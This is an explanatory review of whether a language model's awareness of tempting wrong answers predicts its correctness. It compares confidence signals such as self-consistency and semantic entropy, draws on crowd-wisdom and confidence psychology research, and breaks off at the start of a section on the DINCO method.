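# Does Awareness of Tempting Wrong Answers Predict When a Language Model Is Correct?

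## The question, the confidence signals and how they are scored

Large language models write just as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, and the person asking usually has no answer key. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that separate a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Some come from asking the model how sure it is, and others from sampling its answer many times and measuring the agreement. Another possible signal is the model's awareness of *distractors*, which are wrong answers plausible enough that someone who does not know the right answer may choose them. Language models can often name distractors when asked. It is an open question whether this ability helps predict if the model's own answer is correct, and whether it is more informative than the established signals.

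For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the right answer is Canberra and the obvious distractor is Sydney, a larger and better-known city. A model can show awareness of Sydney in several ways. *Listing* means naming distractors, as when a model asked for tempting wrong answers writes "Sydney". *Predicting others' errors* means saying which distractor other people or other models will choose most often, as when the model writes that most people who miss this question pick Sydney. *Weighing* means assigning each candidate answer a probability of being true. Two models that both list Sydney may weigh it very differently, with one giving it 5% and the other 60%.

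These abilities do not always go together. A geography teacher can list Sydney as a tempting wrong answer and predict how many pupils will choose it, while giving it practically no chance of being right. A model that puts 60% on Sydney may know just as well which cities belong in a quiz about Australia, but it may list Canberra as a tempting wrong answer. Only weighing is tied by definition to the model's own answer, because putting 60% on Sydney leaves at most 40% for Canberra. Listing depends on knowledge of the question, and predicting others' errors depends on knowledge of the people who answer it. A model could do either whether its own answer is right or wrong, so applying evidence about one ability to another requires further argument.

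### Where answer probabilities come from

A language model produces text in tokens, which are word pieces, often three or four characters long. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. If a model assigns a probability of 0.80 to "Can" after the Australia question and 0.95 to "berra" after that, its probability for "Canberra" is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

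A setting called temperature controls how varied the output is. It divides the raw scores before the softmax, so at a low temperature the model picks the top token nearly every time, while a high temperature flattens the probabilities. This setting affects any signal based on repeated sampling, since a model sampled at a temperature near zero will repeat its answer whether or not it is right.

These probabilities are hard to read as confidence because the same answer can be worded in several ways. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" make the same claim but split the probability between them. A multiple-choice format avoids this problem because a single letter stands for each answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models were well calibrated in this format, so answers to which they gave 80% were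 right about 80% of the time. However, the probabilities were relative to the options offered. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell considerably. If a model gives Sydney 5% in a list of four cities, it is comparing Sydney with the other three, and it might give Sydney a different probability when judging that answer alone.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers usually use to adjust chat models, adds a second distortion by shifting probability towards the responses that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained this way looked badly calibrated, although raising the temperature to 2.5 corrected most of the problem on three evaluations. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) instead asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to write out a probability. These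 written probabilities were typically better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often halving the calibration error.

### Four signals of confidence

A model's *verbalized confidence* is the probability of being right that it states in words or numbers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, were the first to train a model to make such statements with good calibration. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions with its own answers, each labelled with its actual accuracy on that type of problem. GPT-3 could then write "61%" or "medium" after an answer, and its stated confidence stayed moderately calibrated on types of problem outside the training set. Tian and colleagues skipped the training and asked for the confidence in the prompt. This approach works with any model that produces text, which explains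 much of its popularity, but the numbers may hardly vary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, under the simplest prompts, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

*P(True)* measures confidence from the model's output probabilities rather than from what it writes. Kadavath and colleagues sampled an answer, asked the same model whether that proposed answer was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true". Other researchers ask for "yes" or "no" instead. For Kadavath and colleagues' largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers that scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, most scores were close to 0.5. Adding examples mainly made the scores match accuracy more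 closely, and did less to help them separate right answers from wrong ones.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested a version of P(True) in which the prompt lists five sampled answers before the model judges one of them. In the Australia case, the prompt might list Canberra three times, Sydney once and Melbourne once before the model judges Canberra. This version already includes candidate wrong answers, so awareness of distractors may outperform P(True) without samples but not P(True) with them. A study that makes this comparison therefore has to specify which version it used.

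*Self-consistency* is the share of repeated samples that agree with the model's main answer. It began as a way to raise accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 worked solutions per problem and took a majority vote over the final answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also found that the size of the majority tracked accuracy closely on those problems, and proposed it as an estimate of uncertainty. They reasoned that correct solutions reach the same answer by different paths, while mistaken solutions are less likely to agree.

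That assumption fits arithmetic slips, which produce scattered wrong answers, but it fits distractors poorly, because a distractor is by definition a wrong answer that many mistakes lead to.

*Semantic entropy* uses the whole spread of the samples and not only the share of the largest group. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it to deal with the problem of wording. The procedure samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers go into one group if each logically implies the other in the context of the question, a test that a second language model carries out. The procedure then adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over groups:

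$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the question, each *c* is a group of answers with the same meaning, and *p(c | x)* is the probability that an answer falls into group *c*. The result is zero when every answer means the same thing and grows as the probability spreads over more meanings. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping with the capital of France. If a model gives probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London", the entropy over wordings is 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers reduces it to 0.33, which reflects the model's uncertainty much better.

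Token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a discrete version for these models, which sets *p(c | x)* to the share of samples in each group, and reports that it performed about as well as the original.

### Ten answers about Australia

Suppose that a model answers the Australia question ten times and produces Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. Self-consistency is 7/10, or 0.7. The discrete semantic entropy is

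$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

in nats, the unit of entropy that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum of 2.30. Both figures suggest moderate confidence in Canberra, which is reasonable. But neither depends on which city is the capital. If the model had said Sydney seven times, Canberra twice and Melbourne once, self-consistency would still be 0.7 and semantic entropy 0.80.

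If all ten samples are Sydney instead, self-consistency rises to 1 and semantic entropy falls to 0. These are the best possible values for both signals, but the answer is wrong. A wrong answer that the model gives consistently and also rates as probably true is called a *confident error*.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that a different random seed would have produced a different claim. They did not design it to detect errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained them. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy computed over wordings. AUROC is a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tasks included errors of every kind,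 so arbitrary errors must have made up a good part of the total for those 2023 models. That share can differ for other models and questions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy scored only 0.58 on questions chosen because they attract common misconceptions.

The same failure occurs in programming. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) describes a model that repeatedly writes incorrect programs that all behave the same way, which gives a semantic entropy of 0. The paper proposes pooling samples from several models, because different models often make different mistakes. For the Australia question, this would help only if some of the other models did not answer Sydney, and several may well give such a popular wrong answer. Another possible remedy is Semantic Energy, which *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*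 (2026) lists among the successors to semantic entropy. It uses the model's raw scores before the softmax, so identical answers can receive different uncertainty scores.

Awareness of distractors would be most useful when all ten sampled answers are identical. The sampling signals have then reached their limits and cannot distinguish ten Canberras from ten Sydneys. If the way a model handles rival answers still differed between the two cases, that difference would provide information that agreement among samples cannot.

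### Calibration and ranking

A confidence signal can be good in two senses. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers. Ranking, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how consistently correct answers receive higher scores than wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) treats these as separate dimensions and describes someone whose confidence ratings perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, but who still assigns 99% confidence to every wrong answer.

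The usual measure of calibration, *expected calibration error* (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It reflects both calibration and ranking. For both measures, lower is better and zero is the best possible value. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

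Suppose a model answers ten questions, six of them correctly. The table shows scores for three ways it might assign confidence, with ECE computed over ten equal-width bins.

| Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 to right answers, 0.85 to wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 0.95 to right answers, 0.05 to wrong ones | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1 |

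With a confidence of 0.60 on every answer, average confidence equals accuracy, so calibration is perfect. But this confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check, because all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied. With 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones, every pair is in the correct order, but the wrong answers have a confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of zero. That gap alone adds 0.34 to the ECE. The uninformative 0.60 also gets the better Brier score, so a study that reported only the Brier score would not show that the other confidences rank the answers better.

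Both patterns occur in practice. Lin and colleagues included a baseline that assigned the same probability to every question, so it could not rank the answers. On a test set of multiplication and division problems, its calibration error was 8.5 percentage points, compared with 19.0 for GPT-3's verbalized numbers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern on Spider, a benchmark in which models translate questions into database queries. P(True) for one Llama model ranked its answers well, with an AUROC of 0.891, but was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.352. A separate model trained to predict the Llama model's correctness had a much lower ECE, 0.028, and a similar AUROC, 0.901.

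Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking. Scores can be rescaled to match accuracy using some questions with known answers, but a signal that puts answers in the wrong order needs new information. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, rescale the scores by adjusting the temperature on 1,000 questions with known answers, and point out that this leaves the order of the scores, and hence the AUROC, unchanged.

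Awareness of distractors should also be tested on how well it ranks answers. AUROC works with any score that ranks answers, but ECE requires a probability. Neither the number of wrong answers a model lists nor semantic entropy is a probability, so ECE applies to them only after they are converted into probabilities.

Some scores fall below 0.5, which means the signal tends to be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports scores of 0.28 to 0.36 for the self-reported confidence of four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half of the 200 questions had no correct answer by design, and many of those concerned invented people or diseases. The result therefore describes small models on questions built to provoke fabrication, and does not show that stated confidence tends to be higher for wrong answers on ordinary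 questions.

An average can also hide large differences between subjects. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) covers the verbalized confidence of 33 models on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. One model had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485, no better than chance, on natural science.

A model that makes no mistakes has no AUROC, since there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 had no AUROC because it answered all 108 forced-choice questions correctly, while GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919 and the smaller GPT-5-nano 0.644. An AUROC based on only a few errors is unreliable, so tests of any confidence signal require harder questions as models improve.

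### What it means to predict correctness

Awareness of distractors can help someone decide whether to trust an answer only if it predicts correctness from question to question within a single model. The model must be right more often, or reliably less often, on questions where it shows more awareness, or a particular kind of awareness, than on the rest. A correlation across models is not enough. Stronger models probably list better distractors and also answer more questions correctly, which would produce such a correlation without indicating which of one model's answers are right.

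It must also add information to the existing signals. If a model lists many distractors on exactly the questions where its ten samples disagree, the length of the list might reach an AUROC of 0.75 without giving a user any information beyond what the samples already provide. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar case for verbalized confidence. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini had an AUROC of 0.751 for verbalized confidence alone, but adding it to a score based on the geometry of the model's reasoning traces improved the result by only 0.002. For Claude on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the corresponding gain was 0.112. How well a signal performs alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to other signals.

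Each confidence signal could in principle add information that the others lack. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares two forms of stated confidence with one derived from token probabilities and finds that the three are only partly correlated. But the added information may not be about correctness. Kumaran and colleagues gave models the option of declining to answer and found that verbalized confidence helped predict when a model would decline, even after accounting for its token probabilities. Verbalized confidence was still worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

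Question difficulty is a likely confounder. Hard questions may have more plausible wrong answers, in which case a long list of distractors indicates that a question is hard, not how well this model understands it. Kadavath and colleagues raised the same concern about a model they trained to predict which questions it could answer, since it might have learned how hard questions are in general. Xiao and colleagues later tested a version of this. They trained Llama3-70B to predict whether it would answer MMLU questions correctly, and trained another company's model, Qwen2.5-72B, to make the same predictions about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%, so Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

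For a user who only wants to know which answers to check, difficulty is perfectly good information, provided that the existing signals do not already capture it. For the claim that awareness of distractors reveals something about the model's own knowledge, difficulty has to enter the analysis as a separate factor. Kumaran and colleagues show how to do this in their study of declining to answer. They ran GPT-4o 20 times on each question with the options shuffled, used the share of correct runs as a measure of difficulty, and put it into a regression beside the model's confidence. The same design carries over to correctness:

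$$\text{log-odds(correct)} = b_0 + b_1\,\text{signal} + b_2\,\text{difficulty} + b_3\,\text{awareness}$$

Here "signal" is an established measure such as self-consistency, and "awareness" is whatever a study measures about distractors. For the strong form of the claim to hold, *b₃* must differ from zero, and including this term must improve the model's predictions of correctness on questions not used to fit it.

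The outcome also depends on how well researchers measure the established signal. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its verbalized confidence fixed and varied only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. Across five open models and four question sets, token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question, compared with 0.702 for verbalized confidence. When the answer followed the prompt that had originally produced it, the average for token probabilities rose to 0.757. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the choice of context clearly reversed which signal looked better.

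Training also affects how well token probabilities predict correctness. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a fine-tuning method, CalibSFT, raised the AUROC of token-probability confidence from 0.836 to 0.877 on questions like those in the training data. If a measure of distractor awareness beats token probabilities read after a bare question in a model without such training, it may have beaten only a weak version of that baseline.

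## Theory: why knowing the wrong answers could signal knowledge or doubt

Two arguments make opposite predictions about whether a model that is aware of distractors is more likely to be correct. One, from research on the judgment of crowds, is that awareness is a sign of knowledge, because someone who knows the truth about a tricky question often also knows how other people get it wrong. The other is that awareness is a sign of doubt, because under the rules of probability, belief in a rival answer leaves less belief for one's own.

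### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2004, Dražen Prelec introduced the *Bayesian truth serum*, a scoring system meant to reward honesty in surveys whose answers nobody can check. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Respondents earn points for accurate predictions and for choosing answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share of the vote to its predicted share. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this kind and found limited and generally weak evidence that they increase truth-telling.

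Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same comparison, but to find the correct answer. Their rule selects the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than respondents predicted. For example, they asked 33 people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because Philadelphia is large and historically important, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. Both groups were about equally confident, so weighting votes by confidence would not have corrected the majority.

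Prelec and colleagues explain why the rule works by imagining two possible worlds, a yes-world in which Philadelphia is the capital and a no-world in which it is not. Their model starts with evidence that everyone shares, which gives the yes-world a probability of 7/12. Each person then receives a private piece of evidence and votes for the likelier answer. The share of people voting yes would be 20/21 in the yes-world and 2/3 in the no-world. Respondents know these figures but not which world is real. Since the no-world is real, two thirds vote yes and the majority is wrong.

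The first step is to work out what each voter believes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a yes voter gives to the yes-world is

$$\frac{\frac{7}{12}\times\frac{20}{21}}{\frac{7}{12}\times\frac{20}{21}+\frac{5}{12}\times\frac{2}{3}}=\frac{2}{3}$$

The same calculation for a no voter gives the no-world a probability of 5/6.

The second step is to work out what each voter predicts. Nobody knows which world is real, so each person averages the two possible vote shares, weighted by belief:

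$$\text{yes voter: } \tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{20}{21}+\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{2}{3}=\tfrac{6}{7}\qquad \text{no voter: } \tfrac{1}{6}\times\tfrac{20}{21}+\tfrac{5}{6}\times\tfrac{2}{3}=\tfrac{5}{7}$$

The last step compares predictions with votes. With two yes voters for every no voter, people predict on average that 17/21 of people, or 81%, will vote yes, but only 67% do. "No" gets 33% of the vote against a predicted 19%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

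The result does not depend on these particular fractions. Yes voters always consider the yes-world more likely than no voters do, which by Bayes' rule is possible only if yes votes are more common in the yes-world. The same holds for "no" in the no-world. The correct answer therefore gets a larger share of votes in the real world than it would in the other. Every prediction is an average of those two shares, so predictions for the correct answer are lower than its actual share.

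Prelec and colleagues also prove that confidence cannot replace these predictions. Their second model uses the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. The starting probability of yes is 1/3, and the yes vote is 2/3 in the yes-world and 1/6 in the no-world. The yes-world is real, so two thirds of people vote yes, as before. Yes voters are 2/3 confident and no voters 5/6 confident. The votes and confidences match the Philadelphia case exactly, but the correct answer is now yes. Only people's predictions of the vote differ, averaging 42% for yes compared with 81% in the Philadelphia model. This is the best theoretical reason to think that predicting others' errors could add information to confidence signals.

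In experiments on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions for which respondents also gave their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting. The reduction relative to majority voting was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. On most general knowledge questions, the average prediction was close to an even split, and there were few chances for the rule to overturn the majority.

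### What changes with a single model

The proof relies on strong assumptions. Respondents share the same starting probabilities, know how the vote would split in each possible world, and reason by Bayes' rule. Given the actual world, each person's private evidence is independent of everyone else's. The number of respondents is infinite, and their evidence must be good enough to identify the truth. Some departures from these assumptions do little harm. For instance, the rule still works if people predict the vote only for the world they consider more likely.

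Independence fails for a single language model. Ten samples from one model share the same weights and training data, so they amount to one informant answering ten times. If the model puts 90% on Sydney as the capital of Australia, more samples will only measure that 90% more precisely. A single model also provides no actual vote. It can predict what percentage of people would say Sydney, but researchers need answers from real people or other models to tell whether Sydney is more or less popular than predicted.

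A language model's predictions about other people's answers may also come from a different source than the theory assumes. In the theory, people infer what others think partly from their own evidence. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) connects this to the false consensus effect, the tendency to expect others to share one's own answer. In one study it cites, students willing to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent" predicted that 61% of other students would do so, while unwilling students predicted 30%. A language model could instead have learned from its training data that many people think Sydney is Australia's capital. Text that mentions this mistake probably names Canberra too, so awareness of the mistake would still be connected with knowledge of the answer. But that connection would depend on what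 people happen to write about, and it would be weakest for mistakes that nobody has documented.

Luo and Liu (2019) faced a related problem in *Machine Truth Serum* when they applied the rule to groups of ordinary classifiers, which have no beliefs about one another. For each classifier, they trained an additional model to predict how many of the others would agree with it. Their method still uses a crowd of different classifiers, while the "surprisingly likely" score adapts the idea to one language model's own probabilities.

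One part of the theory could apply to a single informant. In the two-world model, people who are right give the real world a higher probability than people who are wrong, so their predictions are closer to the actual vote. In the Philadelphia example, people who correctly vote no predict that 71% will vote yes, while people who vote yes predict 86%. The true figure is 67%. Researchers who study teachers' knowledge of their pupils' misconceptions look for a similar link between knowing a subject and predicting errors in it.

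Expecting many people to disagree is a much weaker sign. McCoy and Prelec describe a case in which 80% of people receive evidence for answer A if A is true, and 70% still do if B is true. If both answers start out equally likely, B voters expect about 74% of people to disagree with them. They expect this whether B is true or false, because they don't know which answer is true. So a test of this argument should score how accurately a model predicts the distribution of answers, not just whether it predicts that most people get the question wrong.

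### How rival answers compete

The competition argument needs no crowd. If exactly one candidate answer is true, the probabilities of all the candidates must add up to one:

$$P(\text{own answer}) = 1-\sum P(\text{rival answers})$$

A model can list many distractors and still be nearly certain of its answer, because its certainty is limited by their total probability, not their number. Four distractors at 1% each leave up to 96% for the model's answer, while a single distractor at 40% leaves at most 60%.

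The argument is about belief, so it predicts correctness only as well as the model's beliefs do. A model that gives Sydney a 95% probability of being Australia's capital, and Canberra 3%, gives little weight to rival answers and is wrong. If the model's probabilities sum to one by construction, the rivals' total is one minus its confidence in its answer. That total ranks answers in the reverse order of confidence, so it cannot predict correctness any better.

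A model's confidence in competing answers can add information if it judges each answer separately. Suppose it gives Canberra 90% when asked about Canberra alone, and later gives Sydney 60% when asked about Sydney alone. These judgments are inconsistent, since both cities cannot be the capital. Normalization, which divides each confidence by their sum, reduces the confidence in Canberra to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If Sydney had received 10%, Canberra would have stayed at 90%, so the judgment about Canberra alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

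People show a similar pattern. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, gave 184 students 30 personal finance questions, each with one correct and one wrong option. Some wrong options were more tempting than others, judging by how often high-school students had chosen them in an earlier test. One group chose an answer and stated its confidence in it. Its average confidence hardly differed between questions with more and less tempting wrong options (a standardized difference of 0.15). Another group chose an answer and then rated each option as if it were the only one, and the researchers normalized the two ratings. For this group the difference was 0.67, about as large as the corresponding difference in accuracy. Separate ratings also reduced overconfidence. In a second experiment with 141 students, the ordering was the same but the differences were smaller, and the interaction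 between method and temptingness was not statistically significant.

Sieck and colleagues think that people usually settle on the more familiar option, look for an explanation of why it is true, and neglect the other one. Their account is about human memory, so experiments are needed to test whether language models also neglect rival answers until someone asks about them.

### Why both arguments can be right

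The Philadelphia model contains both effects. In the table, the rival is whichever answer the voter did not choose.

| | No voters (right) | Yes voters (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the rival is true | 17% | 33% |
| Predicted share of people who choose the rival | 71% | 14% |

The people who are right expect the rival answer to be very popular but give it a low probability of being true. The people who are wrong give the rival twice that probability but expect few others to choose it. Being right therefore goes with awareness in the sense of predicting others' errors, while being wrong goes with giving the rival more weight as a possible answer. Both can hold because an answer's popularity and its probability of being true are different quantities.

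Weighing a rival answer is not always a sign of error. In the Columbia model, voters who are right give their rival answer a probability of 33%, while voters who are wrong give theirs only 17%, so the mistaken minority is more confident than the correct majority. Giving a rival answer more probability always lowers confidence, but lower confidence goes with error only where more confident people are more often right.

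Neither argument leads directly to a prediction about listing wrong answers. A model might name Sydney because it knows that people often make this mistake, or because it considers Sydney a serious candidate itself, and the word "Sydney" is the same in both cases. If a study counts both as awareness, the two effects may cancel out, or the result may depend on which reason is more common among its questions.

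### How the mix of questions can reverse the result

Another problem is that some questions have famous wrong answers and others do not. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about common myths and 100 plain questions, and a researcher marks an answer as "aware" if the model also names the main distractor. The following figures are invented.

| Questions | Aware answers that are right | Unaware answers that are right |
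|---|---|---|
| 100 with a famous myth | 60 of 90 (67%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 100 plain | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| All 200 | 79 of 110 (72%) | 75 of 90 (83%) |

Aware answers are right more often than unaware ones within each kind of question, but less often over all 200 questions. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because most aware answers (90 of 110) come from the myth questions, which are harder, while most unaware answers (80 of 90) come from the plain ones.

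Pooling the two groups of questions can reverse the result even when it is measured by AUROC. If awareness counts as a score of 1 and its absence as 0, the AUROC is 0.57 on the myth questions and 0.55 on the plain ones, but 0.42 on the pool. A researcher who saw only the pooled result would conclude that awareness is a sign of error. A different mix of questions could instead make awareness look more strongly connected with correctness than it is within either group.

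As with difficulty in general, a user who only wants to know which answers to check can use the pooled figures, but a claim about the model's own knowledge requires comparing results within each kind of question.

Research on human confidence has a comparable problem. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, used 500 questions to compared untrained people, people with calibration training and experts on the subject. The trained group had the best overall calibration. But people tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so each group would look best calibrated at a particular level of difficulty. The researchers noted that the trained group might have done best only because the test happened to suit it, and concluded that nobody could rank the groups without accounting for difficulty.

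### People who consider reasons against their answer

Psychologists have also tested whether people judge their knowledge better after thinking about why they might be wrong. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, used general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The 68 people in the analysis first answered ten questions normally, choosing an option and giving a probability between 50% and 100% that it was correct. Before answering another ten, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option and rated the strength of each reason.

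Writing reasons reduced average confidence from 72.0% to 69.7%, while accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9%. Overconfidence, the difference between the two, fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. This fall was statistically significant, but the rise in accuracy was not. Resolution, which reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, doubled from 0.009 to 0.018, but this change was not significant either. The experiment therefore showed a clear improvement in calibration but only weak evidence of better resolution.

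A second experiment, with 200 new volunteers, tested which reasons improved calibration. People chose an answer, wrote one reason for it, one reason against it or one of each, and then stated their confidence. Only the group that wrote a reason against its answer became significantly better calibrated, and the improvement was smaller than in the first experiment. Many people found the task difficult, and the researchers excluded 11 of that group's 66 members for writing mostly supporting reasons. The improvement was still significant with them included.

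The written reasons from the first experiment show that people could name an argument for the other option, and even rate it as strong, without being any less confident on that question than on others. The strength of the first reason for the chosen answer had a correlation of 0.66 with confidence, compared with 0.00 for the first reason for the rejected answer and −0.02 for reasons against the chosen answer. Koriat and colleagues suggest that the exercise made people less confident in general, while their confidence on each question still depended on the supporting reasons.

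A general drop in confidence can improve calibration without improving ranking. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein raise a similar concern in *Categorical Confidence* about the few methods that had reduced overconfidence. People may have taken these methods as a hint to change their numbers, without getting a better sense of what they knew.

The original benefit has also been hard to reproduce. Sieck and colleagues cite studies from 1982 and 1992 as examples of failed replications. They suggest that reasons against a favoured answer are hard to recall, and that this difficulty can itself make the answer seem more certain. Allwood and Granhag (1996), in *The Effects of Arguments on Realism in Confidence Judgments*, tested the same people after they wrote arguments against their answers, after they received such arguments ready-made, and with no arguments. The realism of their confidence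 did not differ between the conditions, even though they rated the ready-made arguments as stronger than their own.

Considering every possible outcome can even increase confidence. *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2023) reports ten preregistered studies in which people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences. Some participants also divided 100% of probability among all possible outcomes. Everyone then rated their confidence in their original prediction. The researchers expected the exercise to reduce confidence, but it usually increased it and sometimes had no effect. They concluded that assigning the probabilities seemed to reinforce what people already believed. In Sieck and colleagues' experiments, people judged each option as if it were the only one, and confidence fell. The tasks differed in other ways too, but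 the contrast suggests that how people weigh the alternatives can matter as much as whether they do.

Most of these experiments measure how an exercise changes confidence, not whether people who think of more objections to an answer are more likely to be right. *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) provides some evidence on the second question. The researchers asked 134 students to list their reasons for feeling more or less confident on three questions, and to rate how far each reason concerned something they did not know. Independent raters judged how strongly the reasons favoured the chosen option over the other one, but this balance did not significantly predict accuracy. On questions where the reasons were more about missing knowledge, students were less confident but slightly more often right, by 3.25 percentage points for each step on a seven-point scale. This link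 with accuracy is weak evidence, because the researchers had not predicted it and it did not appear when they compared students' averages. It also concerns awareness of missing information, which a person can have without thinking of any particular wrong answer.

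## Experiments that score each rival answer separately

In Sieck and colleagues' experiments, people who rated each option as if it were the only one became less overconfident. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) use a similar procedure with language models in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. In their method, DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), the model answers a question, produces several rival answers and rates every candidate in a separate prompt, without seeing its other ratings. If it also rates the rivals as probably true, its confidence in the original answer is lowered. Because the model rates how likely each answer is to be true, DINCO tests weighing rather than how many rivals a model can name.

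### Why a model might accept several rival answers

DINCO starts from the hypothesis that a model that knows little about a topic may become overconfident in a claim merely because the claim appears in the prompt. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this *suggestibility*. In their example, a model that does not know when the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan was born may give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They add that this may not be strictly irrational, since the model has different information in each conversation, where somebody has mentioned either 1980 or 1990.

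Together, the two ratings are *incoherent*, meaning that they break the rules of probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses bets to explain why this is a problem. Suppose exactly one of two events will happen, and an agent gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.5. The agent should then be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the first event happens, and 0.50 for a similar ticket on the second. The two tickets cost 1.10 in total and always pay back 1, so the agent is certain to lose 0.10.

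Filbry and colleagues distinguish between asking for such probabilities in separate chats and asking for them in one chat. Using one chat is a weaker test of coherence, because a model that sees all the candidates together can make its probabilities add up regardless of how it would have rated each one alone. DINCO therefore collects each rating separately.

Incoherence alone doesn't show that an answer is wrong. People are incoherent in a regular way, according to research summarized in *Beyond Calibration* (2026): their probabilities for a hypothesis and its opposite add up to about one, but their probabilities for three or more exhaustive hypotheses add up to more than one. If a language model's probabilities added up to the same total on every question, dividing by that total would not change how its answers rank by confidence. Dividing can improve the ranking only if the total tends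 to be higher on questions the model gets wrong.

### Total confidence on right and wrong answers

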